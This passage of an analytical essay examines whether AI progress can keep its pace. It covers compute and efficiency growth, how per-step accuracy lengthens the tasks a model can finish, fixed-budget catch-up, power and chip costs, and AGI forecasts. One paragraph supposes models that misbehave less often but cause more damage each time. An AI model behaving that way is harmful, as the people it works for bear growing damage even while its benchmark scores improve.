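People dispute several of these assumptions, especially that efficiency would keep tripling if compute stopped growing. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need chips, and some methods show their value only in large models. Small models can also become more efficient by training on a larger model's output, but those gains would run out if nobody trained larger models. However, a company that stopped enlarging its biggest training run could give the chips to its researchers. AI systems might also do more of the research, though they would need computing power too. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rates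 GPT-6.2 Astra as its first public release to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

The table keeps the 13 points per tenfold increase and varies the two rates of growth.

| Yearly growth in compute | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 15 points | 11 points |
| 2 times | 10 points | 6 points |
| None | 6 points | 2 points |

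Even the 13 points may not be stable. Models that don't reason at length gained 6 points a year while compute grew just as fast, which is only 5 points per tenfold increase under the same assumptions. Most of the recent pace seems to have come from one change of method, reinforcement learning for long reasoning. The comparison is a little unfair, because developers moved their best efforts to reasoning models after 2024, and Epoch AI's series for the other models ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Reasoning models also use more computation per question, so part of their gain comes from inference rather than training. If developers don't find another method as good, the return to effective compute could fall before its growth slows.

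### Longer tasks from fewer mistakes

Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, offer another reason why small improvements matter. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, the number of steps it can complete half the time is

n = ln 0.5 / ln p ≈ 0.69/(1 − p)

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing a 69-step task without an error. At 99.9 percent, it has the same chance on a task of 693 steps. An increase of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step makes the task ten times as long, and each halving of the error rate about doubles the length.

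The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but they often aren't. A model may build on an earlier mistake, or repair it if it tests its work. Difficulty also varies from step to step. Adding one step that the model gets right only half the time to a 693-step task lowers the model's chance of finishing from 50 to 25 percent, and practice on the easy steps can't raise that chance above 50 percent.

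A figure in IBTimes UK's report shows how hard it is to tell these cases apart. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions in a financial analysis test correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, each attempt would have a 91 percent chance of being right, and the model would answer only 39 percent of the questions correctly ten times in a row. If it always succeeded on some questions and always failed on the rest, the figure would stay at 62.5 percent however many attempts it made.

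Compounding also explains less of METR's trend than it first appears to. Fogelson and colleagues connect it to loss by treating an answer of T tokens as T independent draws. If L here stands for the loss above E on each token, then

accuracy = e^(−LT)

error ≈ L · T, when the error is small

To halve the error, a developer has to halve the loss above E. Fogelson and colleagues say this takes about 90 times the compute, based on Chinchilla's original constants, but the corrected constants give 49 times. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a 49-fold increase takes 17 months, so the error would halve and the horizon would double in that time. METR measured doubling times of three to seven months.

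The rest of the growth has to come from improvements that average loss over ordinary text doesn't measure. Reinforcement learning trains models on complete tasks, and it can improve the few decisions that most affect the result. Models have also become better at noticing mistakes, and developers have given them better tools. The scaling law gives no reason to expect these gains to continue at the same speed.

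### When a fixed budget catches up

Fogelson and colleagues' distinction between capped scores and open-ended measures also applies to training. They compare a leading developer, whose spending grows exponentially, with one on a fixed budget that benefits only from better chips and methods. They call a measure "meek" if the gap between the two eventually closes, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Every bounded measure is meek, including loss and any percentage score. Under mild conditions, an unbounded measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C). If it grows at exactly that rate, the gap settles at a constant, and if it grows faster, the gap also persists.

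Two hypothetical developers illustrate the difference. Both start from Chinchilla's level, 0.157 above E, but one multiplies its effective compute by 15 a year and the other by 3, the growth rates used above.

| Years | Gap in loss | Gap on the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 9 points |
| 3 | 0.050 | 27 points |
| 10 | 0.021 | 89 points |
| 20 | 0.003 | 178 points |

After twenty years, nobody could tell the two models apart by their loss, although one would have used trillions of times more compute. No developer could keep up that growth for so long, so the lower rows only show how the two measures behave.

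Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. One checks an agent's code every few hours and wants as few errors as possible in each piece, so a cheap model will eventually serve her almost as well as an expensive one. The other wants to hand over the longest task the agent can complete with a tolerable failure rate, and the length of that task has no upper limit.

Similar reasoning applies to harm. If each year a model misbehaves half as often but each incident does three times as much damage, the expected damage grows by half every year even as the model's benchmark score improves. The choice between the two kinds of measure therefore depends on what people need, which can't be read off a chart of scores.

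### Repeated doublings of efficiency

A company could also keep its spending on energy and hardware constant and rely on getting more computation from them. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, works out how far this would go. He separates logical compute, the amount of calculation in the scaling law, from the time and power it takes to carry it out:

power × time = logical compute / efficiency

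Efficiency here covers chips, lower-precision arithmetic, model design and the software that keeps the chips busy. If it doubles β times a year and the yearly budget stays the same, the share of the original loss above E that remains after t years is

X(t) = (1 + (2^(βt) − 1)/(β ln 2))^(−κ)

where κ is the exponent for compute. Lu uses 0.063, close to Kaplan's figure, while the corrected Chinchilla formula gives 0.178. The table shows X after ten years for both.

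| Efficiency | κ = 0.063 | κ = 0.178 |
|---|---|---|
| Never improves | 86% | 65% |
| Doubles every 2 years | 75% | 45% |
| Doubles every 16 months | 69% | 35% |

Without improvements in efficiency, a decade of steady work removes between a seventh and a third of the remaining loss. Even this overstates the progress, because the formula treats all the compute since the start as if it went into one model. Developers actually train a new model every few months and can't reuse most of the last one's computation.

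Lu concludes that continued scaling requires efficiency to double repeatedly. That follows if the budget is constant, but he concedes that larger clusters and more power can also sustain progress for a time, and so far they have. The evidence on how fast efficiency improves is mixed. Lu cites an image-recognition task for which training efficiency doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, and a 280-fold fall in the price of GPT-3.5-level answers between late 2022 and late 2024, or about four halvings a year. He warns against comparing the two, since one concerns training and the other the price of using a model.

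Prices are still falling quickly. IBTimes UK reports that in OpenAI's results, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The earlier model's release had begun only eleven weeks before. Cheaper answers make AI more useful and bring in money for training, but they don't by themselves make the next training run cheaper.

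### Money, power and chips

Fivefold annual growth in compute raises costs steeply, because chips don't improve nearly that fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that a frontier run now costs about $500 million. If each dollar buys 40 percent more computation every year, that cost would grow 3.6-fold a year. The company also has to have the chips, which cost 16 times as much as the run if a run takes three months and chips last four years.

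| Years from now | Cost of the largest run | Hardware it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.5 billion | $8 billion |
| 1 | $1.8 billion | $29 billion |
| 2 | $6.4 billion | $100 billion |
| 3 | $23 billion | $360 billion |
| 4 | $81 billion | $1.3 trillion |

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in total in 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. On the assumptions above, one developer's training hardware would cost half of that total in three years and nearly twice that total in four. A company could delay these costs somewhat by renting its chips, using them to serve customers between runs, or training for six months instead of three. Doubling the length of the run would delay them by less than seven months at this rate of growth.

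If training computation grows fivefold a year and chips do 40 percent more computation per unit of energy each year, the power needed grows about 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, as the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026. To keep pace, it would need 3.4 gigawatts after one year, 12 after two and 43 after three, the output of about forty large nuclear reactors. Developers have some slack because a training run need not fill the whole site today and can be spread over several sites. If a run now used a tenth of Colossus 2, it could grow at this pace for almost two years before it filled the site.

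The supply of new chips is growing quickly, but less than fivefold a year. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, reported in August that its quarterly revenue had risen by 106 percent in a year, to $96.2 billion. With 40 percent more computation per dollar, those sales would provide 2.9 times as much new computing power as a year earlier. The largest training runs can grow faster than the chip supply for some years by taking a bigger share of it, but chips used for training can't serve paying customers at the same time.

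Epoch AI examined these constraints in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) and concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, with power and chips as the tightest limits. The largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, so at fivefold annual growth they would reach that size in less than five years. Human text would become scarce at around the same time. But this estimate covers only technical feasibility. Runs that large would require companies to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, which they will do only if each generation of models earns enough to pay for the next. Funding may therefore become the limit before electricity does, and growth in compute could slow well before 2030.

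### Forecasts and their conditions

Forecasters who extend the recent trends expect models to complete much longer tasks within two or three years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) of AI Futures, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimate that the horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Starting from 16 hours in the spring of 2026, the horizon would reach a year of full-time work, about 2,000 hours, in the autumn of 2028. Anthropic expects models to manage tasks that take a person weeks in 2027, if the trend holds. Both forecasts would fail if the inputs grew more slowly and nothing else made up for it.

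Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+" because he argues that reinforcement learning becomes expensive to scale up once it is a large share of training. *METR Time Horizons* similarly predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizable fraction of compute. Its writer still gives a median of three years to artificial general intelligence (AGI), so expecting a slowdown is compatible with expecting AGI soon. The ECI showed no slowing in 2026, but that doesn't test Ord's forecast, which starts in 2027.

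The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. Their median date for AGI was 2050, while a group of forecasters with strong records gave a median of 2047. These dates are less comparable with the others than they look, partly because the institute's definition requires a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80 percent chance, and counting the other 20 percent would push the expert median later than 2050. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Hong's test of real work is evidence against that, since even the two models at the top of the index failed it.

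The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes three plausible outcomes for progress up to 2030: it could slow or level off because of shortages of data or energy, continue at the present rate, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate its own development. Such a wide range is reasonable because the outcome depends on how fast compute can grow, how much efficiency depends on compute, and how much research AI can take over, and the available evidence doesn't settle any of these.

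The index may not settle the matter quickly either. From 174, the record would rise to 188 after a year at the recent pace, or to 180 after a year on efficiency alone, as in the illustration above. Record scores have 90 percent intervals of 5 to 6 points, and scores change between editions, so one year's results might not clearly distinguish the two. After two years the difference would be 16 points.
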